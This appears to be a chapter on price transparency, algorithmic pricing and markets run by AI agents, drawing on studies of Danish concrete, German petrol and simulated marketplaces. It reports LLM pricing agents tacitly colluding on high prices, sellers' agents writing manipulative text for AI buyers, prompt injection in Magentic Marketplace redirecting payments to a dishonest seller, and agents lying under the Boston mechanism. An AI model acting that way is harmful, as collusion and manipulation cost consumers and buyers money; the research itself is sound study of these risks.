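When discounts are secret, a firm that loses an order cannot tell whether a rival undercut it or the builder cancelled the project. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a model in which demand sometimes disappears for a month and each firm sees only its own sales. If the firms excused every bad month, each could undercut the other and blame bad luck. They therefore have to start a price war after any month without orders, even if nobody has cheated.

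Suppose demand disappears in one month out of five and δ is 0.9. In the example with two concrete firms, each price war must then last at least two months to deter cheating. With two-month wars, each firm expects a total discounted profit of about 29,800 kroner. If the firms could see each other's prices, they would not need price wars and would each expect 40,000. If demand disappeared half the time or more, no price war would be long enough to support the high price.

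The Council's figures removed most of this uncertainty. A firm that started giving discounts in February 1994 would have shown lower prices in the April figures, which came out in early July, five months after the discounts began. According to the table, that is quick enough for two sellers but not for three. Real firms are probably more patient, though, because a δ of 0.9 a month means valuing a krone in a year's time at only 28 øre.

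The firms could not easily have collected the same information themselves. Albaek and colleagues point out that a firm with a reason to give secret discounts also has a reason to lie about them to its trade association, and that the Council would probably have objected to firms sharing their prices this way. The Council's figures came from invoices, so rivals could believe them. Disclosure may have had a similar effect on American railways. Two studies that Albaek and colleagues cite found that the price of carrying grain rose after Congress made railways disclose their contracts.

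### Fuel prices that fell

Germany's competition authority also thought hidden prices were weakening competition, in this case between petrol stations. Since 2013 every station has had to report each price change to a central database in real time, and phone apps and websites pass the prices on to drivers. Montag, Sagimuldina and Winter (2026), in *When Does Mandatory Price Disclosure Lower Prices?*, compared German prices with those in France, which had no such change.

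In an article on the research, Montag reports that disclosure cut petrol prices by 4 to 6 cents a litre and diesel prices by 2 to 4 cents. The cuts were about 3 per cent of the pump price for petrol and 2 per cent for diesel, but most of that price is tax and crude oil, and stations' margins were only around 10 cents.

The apps lowered diesel prices less than petrol prices, even though diesel drivers travel about twice as far as petrol drivers and used the apps more. Montag's explanation is that diesel drivers already paid attention to prices, so they learned less from the apps. Reading out prices on local radio lowered them further. Fuel stations with no rival within 5 kilometres cut their prices least, and prices fell somewhat more where there were more competitors.

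In a second example, Ater and Rigbi (2018), in *The Effects of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices*, found that supermarket prices in Israel fell as more shoppers used comparison websites. An earlier version, *The Effect of Mandatory Disclosure of Supermarket Prices*, estimated the fall at 4 to 5 per cent relative to control groups. In Israel, prices fell most at shops with weaker local competition, so the number of nearby sellers does not have the same effect everywhere.

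These cases differ from Danish concrete mainly in who learned something new. German fuel companies already knew each other's prices well, but many drivers did not know them. In Denmark, publication showed concrete firms each other's discounts, which they had not known before. Builders learned what other customers had paid three months earlier, but they still had to negotiate their own price.

An understanding not to undercut each other is also easier for firms to keep when their products are uniform. Concrete of one grade is the same whoever makes it, so firms can tell what counts as undercutting. When products vary, they also have to decide whether a better product or a Christmas promotion breaks the understanding. But petrol is as uniform as concrete, so the type of product cannot explain why German petrol prices fell.

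Publishing prices can raise them even when buyers use the information and sellers do not collude. *Information, Prices and Buyer Entry* (2026) models a market in which visible prices attract buyers who would otherwise stay away because entry is costly. The extra demand can raise prices by more than the stronger competition between sellers lowers them.

### Rules, current offers and past conduct

Market transparency can mean publishing the rules, the current offers, or what each firm did in the past. Publishing the rules, as Google agreed to do for its auctions, does not reveal whether a particular firm has cut its price. Publishing current offers lets buyers accept the best one, but rivals can see the offers too.

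Colluding sellers benefit most from records of each firm's past conduct. A builder cannot buy at last quarter's price, but a rival can use it to see who gave a discount. Likewise, publishing every bid in an auction would help bidders check the auctioneer, but would also show a ring of bidders which member had broken the agreement. A regulator can reduce the danger by publishing averages for the whole industry, which do not identify anyone, or by waiting until the figures are too old to act on.

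### Pricing programs at German petrol stations

Software weakens the distinction between current offers and past conduct, because a program that reads the German database all day can record every rival's price changes. It can also respond at once, which cuts the delay T in the condition for collusion almost to zero.

Such software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stations do not announce that they use it, so Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred its use from how often a station changed its price, how fast it reacted to rivals, and how it responded to crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures changed abruptly within four weeks. About a fifth of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017.

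Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect profits. To reduce this problem, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, report that adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted, by almost 40 per cent compared with places where none did. Stations without local rivals did not gain. On a margin of 10 cents a litre, a 40 per cent rise is 4 cents, about what disclosure had saved petrol drivers.

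Where every station had adopted the software, stations became more likely to answer a rival's price cut immediately with one of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The theory of collusion predicts this, since a station gains little from a price cut that its rivals match at once. However, the study infers adoption from behaviour, and its data cannot show whether neighbouring stations used the same program. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that the fuel brands or software firms broke the law.

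### Language models that set prices

Earlier pricing programs needed long and costly training, but large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, don't need it for each new market. Airlines including Delta have begun to use generative AI in pricing. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested whether these models would keep prices high without being told to.

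Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 each set the price for one of two competing firms over 300 periods. After each period they received both prices and their own sales and profit, and they could write notes to use in later periods. They were instructed to maximise long-run profit. They could not communicate, and nobody told them that the competitor was a program.

In this simulated market, each unit cost 1 to make, and a firm charging p₁ against a rival's p₂ sold

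100 × e^(4(2 − p₁)) ÷ (e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)) + 1)

units. Buyers did not all go to the cheaper firm, so the firms made some profit even when they competed.

| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47, the competitive price | 22.3 | 22.3 |
| Both charge 1.92, the price one owner of both would set | 33.8 | 33.8 |
| First charges 1.66, second charges 1.92 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

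The last row shows roughly the best the first firm can do by undercutting. If its rival responded by charging 1.47 forever, undercutting would pay only if the first firm's δ were below about 0.39.

Fish and colleagues ran 42 of these markets, using one set of instructions in half of them and a second set in the other half. The first set told the program not to "take actions which undermine profitability". The second reminded it that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both sets. They averaged 1.69 with the second set and were substantially higher with the first, which also brought profits close to the maximum.

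To find out why, the researchers restarted past runs and replaced a program's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The program then charged 0.039 more on average, about 5 per cent of the highest joint-profit markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by a similar amount. So concern about price wars explains part of the result, but perhaps only a small part. The programs also punished each other only mildly. With the first instructions, a program responded to a rival's cut of 10 cents by cutting its own price by about 1 cent in the next period. High prices might therefore be partly due to a habit of leaving prices alone. Lack of skill is a less likely cause, because GPT-4 quickly found the most profitable price when it had no competitor.

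In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, using the first instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the median 1.72. They also ran first-price auctions with two GPT-4 bidders. Each bidder's average profit was 11.5 per cent of the object's value when the instructions stressed that lower bids mean lower payments, and 0.6 per cent when the instructions stressed that higher bids win more often.

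In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1, a model anyone can download, to test how easily the high prices break down. They told some programs to maximise profit over a shorter time.

| Programs setting prices | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient | 22% |
| Two short-sighted | About 0 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
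| Two, one of which sees less about rivals' past prices | 7% |
| Three patient | 36% |
| Four patient | 11% |
| Five patient | 3% |

In the fourth row, hiding some of the price history from one seller removed two-thirds of the price rise, which is roughly the Danish experience in reverse. The result for three sellers does not fit the simple theory, although three sellers took longer than two to settle on high prices. Pairing a language model with an older kind of program that learns by trial and error left prices only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. Real firms will often use different programs and data, so experiments with identical ones probably overstate the danger. But pairing a larger and a smaller version of the same model hardly reduced prices, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead.

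### What regulators have done

Competition law in most countries targets communication between firms, so a firm does not break it merely by buying pricing software. Economists have suggested banning particular pricing rules, such as automatically responding to any rival's price cut, or testing programs in simulated markets before firms use them. Testing suits language models better than bans, because they have no written pricing rule to inspect and a single sentence in their instructions can change the prices they set.

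Regulators have a clearer target when rivals feed their data into the same program. More than 20 lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 accused RealPage, which sells rent-setting software to landlords, of letting them coordinate on higher rents. Keppo and colleagues say the US Justice Department's own case against RealPage was aimed at information sharing. In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official there, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance" and that a company cannot claim to take the law seriously if nobody understands how its pricing technology works.

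Germany instead restricted when petrol stations can raise prices. Since 1 April 2026 they have been allowed to do so only once a day, at noon, though they can cut prices at any time. Violations can bring fines of up to €100,000 (Rengier and Preetz 2026, *Tackling High Fuel Prices*). *Predictable Prices, Higher Margins?* (2026) compares the two weeks before the change with the two weeks after it. Margins on petrol rose by 5 to 6 cents a litre, while margins on diesel did not change significantly. One possible reason for the rise is that a station that cuts its price in the afternoon can't raise it again until the next noon, which makes cutting riskier. Two weeks during an energy crisis are too short a period to show whether the rise will last.

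## Test marketplaces run by AI agents

German petrol stations use software to set their prices, but people still choose where to fill up. An AI agent can take over the buying too. It is a program, usually built on a large language model, that searches for sellers, haggles and pays on a user's behalf. Random-bidding programs follow rules simple enough to analyse with probability, but language-model agents negotiate in ordinary sentences, so researchers have to build test marketplaces to see what they do.

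In October 2025 Microsoft released a marketplace of this kind that anyone can download and modify. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, gave every customer an assistant agent and every business a service agent. A purchase takes five steps:

1. The assistant receives a request, such as a plate of flautas from a restaurant with outdoor seating and live music.
2. It searches a directory, which returns the names and descriptions of businesses.
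3. It sends messages to some of them, and their service agents answer questions about menus, prices and amenities.
4. Service agents send proposals that list items and prices.
5. The assistant pays for a proposal.

The researchers generated all the customers and businesses. Some markets contained Mexican restaurants and others contractors for hire, and the larger ones had 100 customers and 300 businesses. At the start, assistants didn't know which businesses suited their customer, and businesses didn't know what customers wanted, so the agents had to find out by talking.

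A purchase gives the customer a utility, in dollars, of

V × F − P,

where V is twice the average price of the items requested and P is the price paid. F is 1 if the order meets every part of the request and 0 if it misses anything. Suppose flautas cost $11 on average, so V is $22. A restaurant with everything the customer wants that charges $10 provides a gain of $12. One that charges $8 but has no live music causes a loss of $8. Bansal and colleagues added these figures up across customers and called the total consumer welfare. It differs from the gains from trade, because a lower price raises it even though the seller loses the same amount.

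The tests used models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and several small models that anyone can download.

### More choice, worse purchases

In one version of the market, an ideal search gave each assistant the three businesses that best matched the request, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. All the models did worse with an ordinary search that matched words on menus. The six commercial models still beat a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu, regardless of its amenities, so their conversations with sellers were useful.

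When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, welfare fell by 4 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft reports that welfare with Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 1,800 to 600. A careful shopper should never lose by seeing more options, since it can ignore the extra ones. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better.

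Part of the explanation may be that assistants tended to buy from whoever answered first. The first proposal won between 60 and 100 per cent of the time and the third almost never did, which usually gave the fastest seller a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Taking the first offer hurts buyers when some offers are better than others. If three restaurants offer the same meal at $9, $11 and $13 and reply in random order, a buyer who takes the first offer pays $11 on average instead of $9. Sellers would also have more reason to speed up their replies than to cut their prices.

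Changing the market's rules could probably reduce this problem without any change to the models. A platform could hold all the proposals until a deadline and deliver them together, much as Feeding America offers many truckloads at once.

### Sellers who write for AI buyers

Bansal and colleagues also let some businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions. Some of it used tactics familiar from advertising aimed at people, such as fake awards, false claims of popularity and scare stories about competitors. The rest was prompt injection, text disguised as instructions to the buyer's AI model.

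Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of the manipulation. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were mostly unaffected, though the more forceful prompt injections sometimes worked on Gemini. With GPT-4o and two of the small models, prompt injection often redirected every payment to the dishonest business, and false claims about awards and popularity also increased its sales.

A seller can profit by adding a sentence of marketing to a product's description. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) had AI models choose between two nearly identical products, one of which had such a sentence. They raised that product's price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of wording seemed equally powerful at equal prices, each winning at least 95 per cent of choices, but the price increases needed to cancel their effects ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 per cent. At the upper end,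 a model would be equally likely to choose a $100 pair of headphones or a nearly identical pair with the added sentence at $121.40.

Some of these sentences, such as a claim about how many customers chose the product, would be useful information if true. Others gave no information. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" means the same as "1 out of 10 buyers returns it", yet the difference in wording produced one of the largest premiums. Most of the models tested were older ones such as GPT-4o.

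*Toolflation* (2026) used much newer models on both sides of the market. The buyers were two coding agents, running Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, that needed software tools. The sellers' agents ran on those two models and three others from 2026, for a total of 20 markets. The study reports that the sellers' agents spontaneously tuned their descriptions to appeal to AI buyers, which distorted the markets. In Magentic Marketplace, researchers had written the manipulative text, but by late 2026 ordinary sales agents were producing their own. A platform can therefore no longer assume that only a few dishonest sellers will try to manipulate buyers.

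### Matching without prices

Some markets match people without using prices, such as those that match pupils with schools or newly trained doctors with hospitals. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared five sets of matching rules with free negotiation. GPT-5.2 or Gemini 2.5 Flash played all five applicants and all five places in each market.

One of the rules, the Boston mechanism, can reward applicants for lying about their preferences. Boston once used it to assign pupils to schools, and under it every acceptance is final. Suppose Amy most wants to work at company X, with company Y as her second choice. X prefers another applicant, and Y prefers Amy to Cara, who has put Y first. Amy applies to X and is rejected, and by then Y has hired Cara. If Amy had listed Y first, Y would have hired her instead.

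Under deferred acceptance, companies hold applicants provisionally. When X turns Amy down, she applies to Y, which drops Cara and holds Amy instead. Amy loses nothing by applying to X first, and the rule is strategy-proof for applicants. It also produces a stable result, meaning that no applicant and company would both prefer each other to their matches.

In free negotiation, agents exchanged messages for up to 30 rounds and could make or accept applications at any time. When the researchers paired them at random in each round, the result was stable in at most 60 per cent of runs in any setting. Agents who could choose whom to contact did better, but in most settings their results were stable in less than 70 per cent of runs. Deferred acceptance produced stable results in at least 86 per cent of runs in every setting. The other rules give up some stability for efficiency. Under one, applicants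 choose in a random order, and the result was efficient in at least 99 per cent of runs in every setting, compared with at most 46 per cent under random pairing.

The agents were also more honest than people have been in laboratory experiments with similar rules:

| Rule | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest AI agents | Honest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
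| Adjusted deferred acceptance, which cancels some pointless rejections | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Choosing in random order | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Top trading cycles, in which applicants swap priorities | Yes | Mostly 70–90% with Gemini | 56–96% |

The comparison with people is best in the first two rows, where Hoshino and colleagues reused the instructions and preferences from an earlier experiment. Under the Boston mechanism, where lying can help, the agents lied much more often than people did and usually gained by it. Hoshino and colleagues conclude that rules that are only roughly strategy-proof may be riskier with AI agents than with people, who often miss the chance to cheat.

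Some agents apparently recognised famous mechanisms from their training data, which may partly explain their honesty. The instructions did not name the rules or say when honesty was best, but these agents did both in their written reasoning. Such recognition would not help with an unfamiliar mechanism. The agents also lied more when the same rules described a job market instead of a school or nursery. Economic theory predicts no such difference, since the choices and rewards were the same.

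### Eighteen traders who could cheat

In the matching experiments, the agents could not break a deal. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) let agents take the other side's goods and deliver nothing in return. They ran 18 copies of DeepSeek-V3, each instructed to care only about its own total score.

The copies differed only in what they could make. Each could produce one of three goods. It lost 1 point for each unit it made, scored 3 for each unit it consumed of the other two goods, and scored nothing for consuming its own. A trader who made two units and swapped them for one of each of the other goods gained 6 − 2 = 4, while one who never traded gained nothing. Krugman's identical countries chose their specialities, whereas Ng and Shen assigned them to the copies, but in both cases the gains come from identical traders making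 different things.

An honest swap of one unit for another gains each side 2. A cheat gains 3, because it keeps its own unit and can trade it again, and its victim loses 1. If the victim never deals with the cheat again and the cheat cannot find another partner, cheating pays only if

3 > 2/(1 − δ),

where δ is the weight on the next round, as it was on the next month for the concrete firms. This means a δ below one-third. Traders could see their past dealings with each partner, so repeated trade gave them a good reason to be honest even without any formal rules.

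Ng and Shen then tested seven sets of rules on top of free conversation, over 200 rounds. From round 51 they added saboteurs who always cheated, and by the end 16 of the 34 traders were saboteurs. The table shows the total gain of an average honest trader.

| Rule added to free conversation | Total gain |
|---|---|
| A mediator carries out trades that both sides hand over to it | 1,556 |
| Traders can cut ties with partners and ask for new ones | 1,352 |
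| A regulator warns, fines and suspends cheats | 1,288 |
| None | 1,209 |
| Traders can sign contracts with a penalty for breach | 1,130 |
| Everyone can see each trader's reputation score | 1,105 |
| Victims can pay a fee to take cheats to court | 852 |
| Traders can pay to punish others | 685 |

The mediator was the most successful because it prevented cheating instead of punishing it. When both sides submitted a trade to it, it delivered both halves at no charge. Traders used it for 58 per cent of their deals, and nobody cheated in the rest. Contracts worked badly because agreeing on one took several steps. They cut the number of trades from 12,563 to 2,717, and traders still broke 21 per cent of those that came due. Few victims paid to take a cheat to court, and most traders left others to pay for punishment.

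Ng and Shen ran each set of rules only once, so some of the ranking may be luck. When they later replaced the simple saboteurs with ones run by a language model, honest traders' gains rose by 14 per cent in the first attempt, which shows how large the effect of luck could be. In the table, only the mediator, courts and punishment differ from having no rules by more than that. The mediator's lead of 29 per cent is more convincing. The most effective saboteurs sent traders private messages that cited real trades and invented bad motives for them that nobody could check. These messages cut gains by 13 per cent but did not stop trade.

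The simulation's own software acted as the mediator, so the mediator could not steal. A real mediator would handle both sides' goods, and traders would have to trust it the way advertisers trusted Google's exchange.

In *Diagon*, Liu, Shang and Jin (2026) studied 25 agents that traded work such as coding and data analysis. The agents ran on five small models and had five different skills. When they traded, the value per completed task, after computing costs, was 1.58 times as high as when they did their own tasks. The rules guaranteed a worker half the agreed price and let the buyer decide on the rest after seeing the work. Buyers underpaid for 14 per cent of adequate work, partly because they were bad at judging work of middling quality.

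Liu and colleagues then told agents which company's model they were dealing with. Agents began trading mostly with copies of their own model, and neither their wealth nor the quality of the work improved.

### A separate economy for agents

To keep such problems away from everyone else, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind suggest in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) creating linked markets for AI agents, with only limited connections to human markets and perhaps their own currency. They expect agents to end up trading directly in the ordinary economy unless someone designs an alternative.

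They give two main reasons for limiting the connections between agents' markets and the wider economy. The first is that agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react, so a failure could spread quickly. In the "flash crash" of 2010, which many people blame on automated trading, American share prices suddenly collapsed. With fewer connections, a similar crash among agents would do less damage outside their market. The second reason is inequality, since people with better agents may get better deals. In a separate market, the designers could give each user the same amount of currency to bid for computing power, data and other shared resources. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's test for such an auction is that nobody should afterwards prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own. Feeding America already uses a special currency, called shares, though it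 issues them according to need.

One objection to a separate economy for agents is that agents are useful because of their connections. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity?*, expect the gains to come from cheaper searching, negotiating and contracting on behalf of people, which requires agents to deal with ordinary businesses. A separate economy could also become a "walled garden", a closed platform where one company controls whom agents can deal with. Bansal and colleagues designed their marketplace to avoid this.

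Tomašev and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a completely sealed market "would be useless", that better agents might still bid more cleverly even with equal budgets, and that no single organisation controls how connected the markets are. The remaining connections would bring back some of the danger. If people can exchange the agents' currency for dollars, a trader can profit from moving a price inside the separate market, as bettors on Polymarket profited from moving the price of Bitcoin. Food banks have less reason to try this because they can't use their shares to buy anything else.

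### Assigned tastes and real belongings

Researchers decide what each buyer in a simulation wants, so they can measure efficiency, as Smith could with the cards in his classroom markets. They can also change one rule and leave everything else the same, which would be hard in a real market. Such tests are particularly good at finding faults. If assistants accept the first offer when their instructions are clear and nobody is trying to exploit the habit, they will probably also do so when sellers have learned to answer first.

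Good results are weaker evidence because they can depend on the tastes researchers give the agents. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a simulated sale of ten pairs of headphones to AI shoppers. When all the shoppers had mainstream tastes, the mechanism's own check showed that it could not allocate the headphones properly. After the researchers replaced four of them with shoppers who wanted something different, the mechanism reached 99.1 per cent of the highest possible total utility. Results can also depend on how difficult the task is. In *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), AI traders each held part of the information about an asset's value. In the shortest markets, the average squared error in the price was 0.11 when the pieces were easy to combine and 0.46 when they were very hard to combine.

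The agents also have no personal stake in the outcome. They pursue a score because they are instructed to, and their owners' livelihoods do not depend on the results. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), which tested markets of 12 to 20 agents running Claude Opus 4.8, describes its systems as "not markets, not deployments".

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) came closer to a real market. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told an AI interviewer what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents then negotiated without further help and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees exchanged the actual goods.

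In parallel markets whose deals did not count, Anthropic secretly gave some people Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of the stronger Claude Opus 4.5. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less, compared with a median price of $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect. People rated the two models' deals as equally fair, so those with the weaker agent did not notice that they were getting worse prices.

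The participants were volunteers from an AI company, spending money the company had given them, so they may have been easier to please than ordinary customers. Still, the experiment tested whether agents could learn what people want, which a simulation with assigned tastes cannot do. The interviews lasted less than ten minutes, and one agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.
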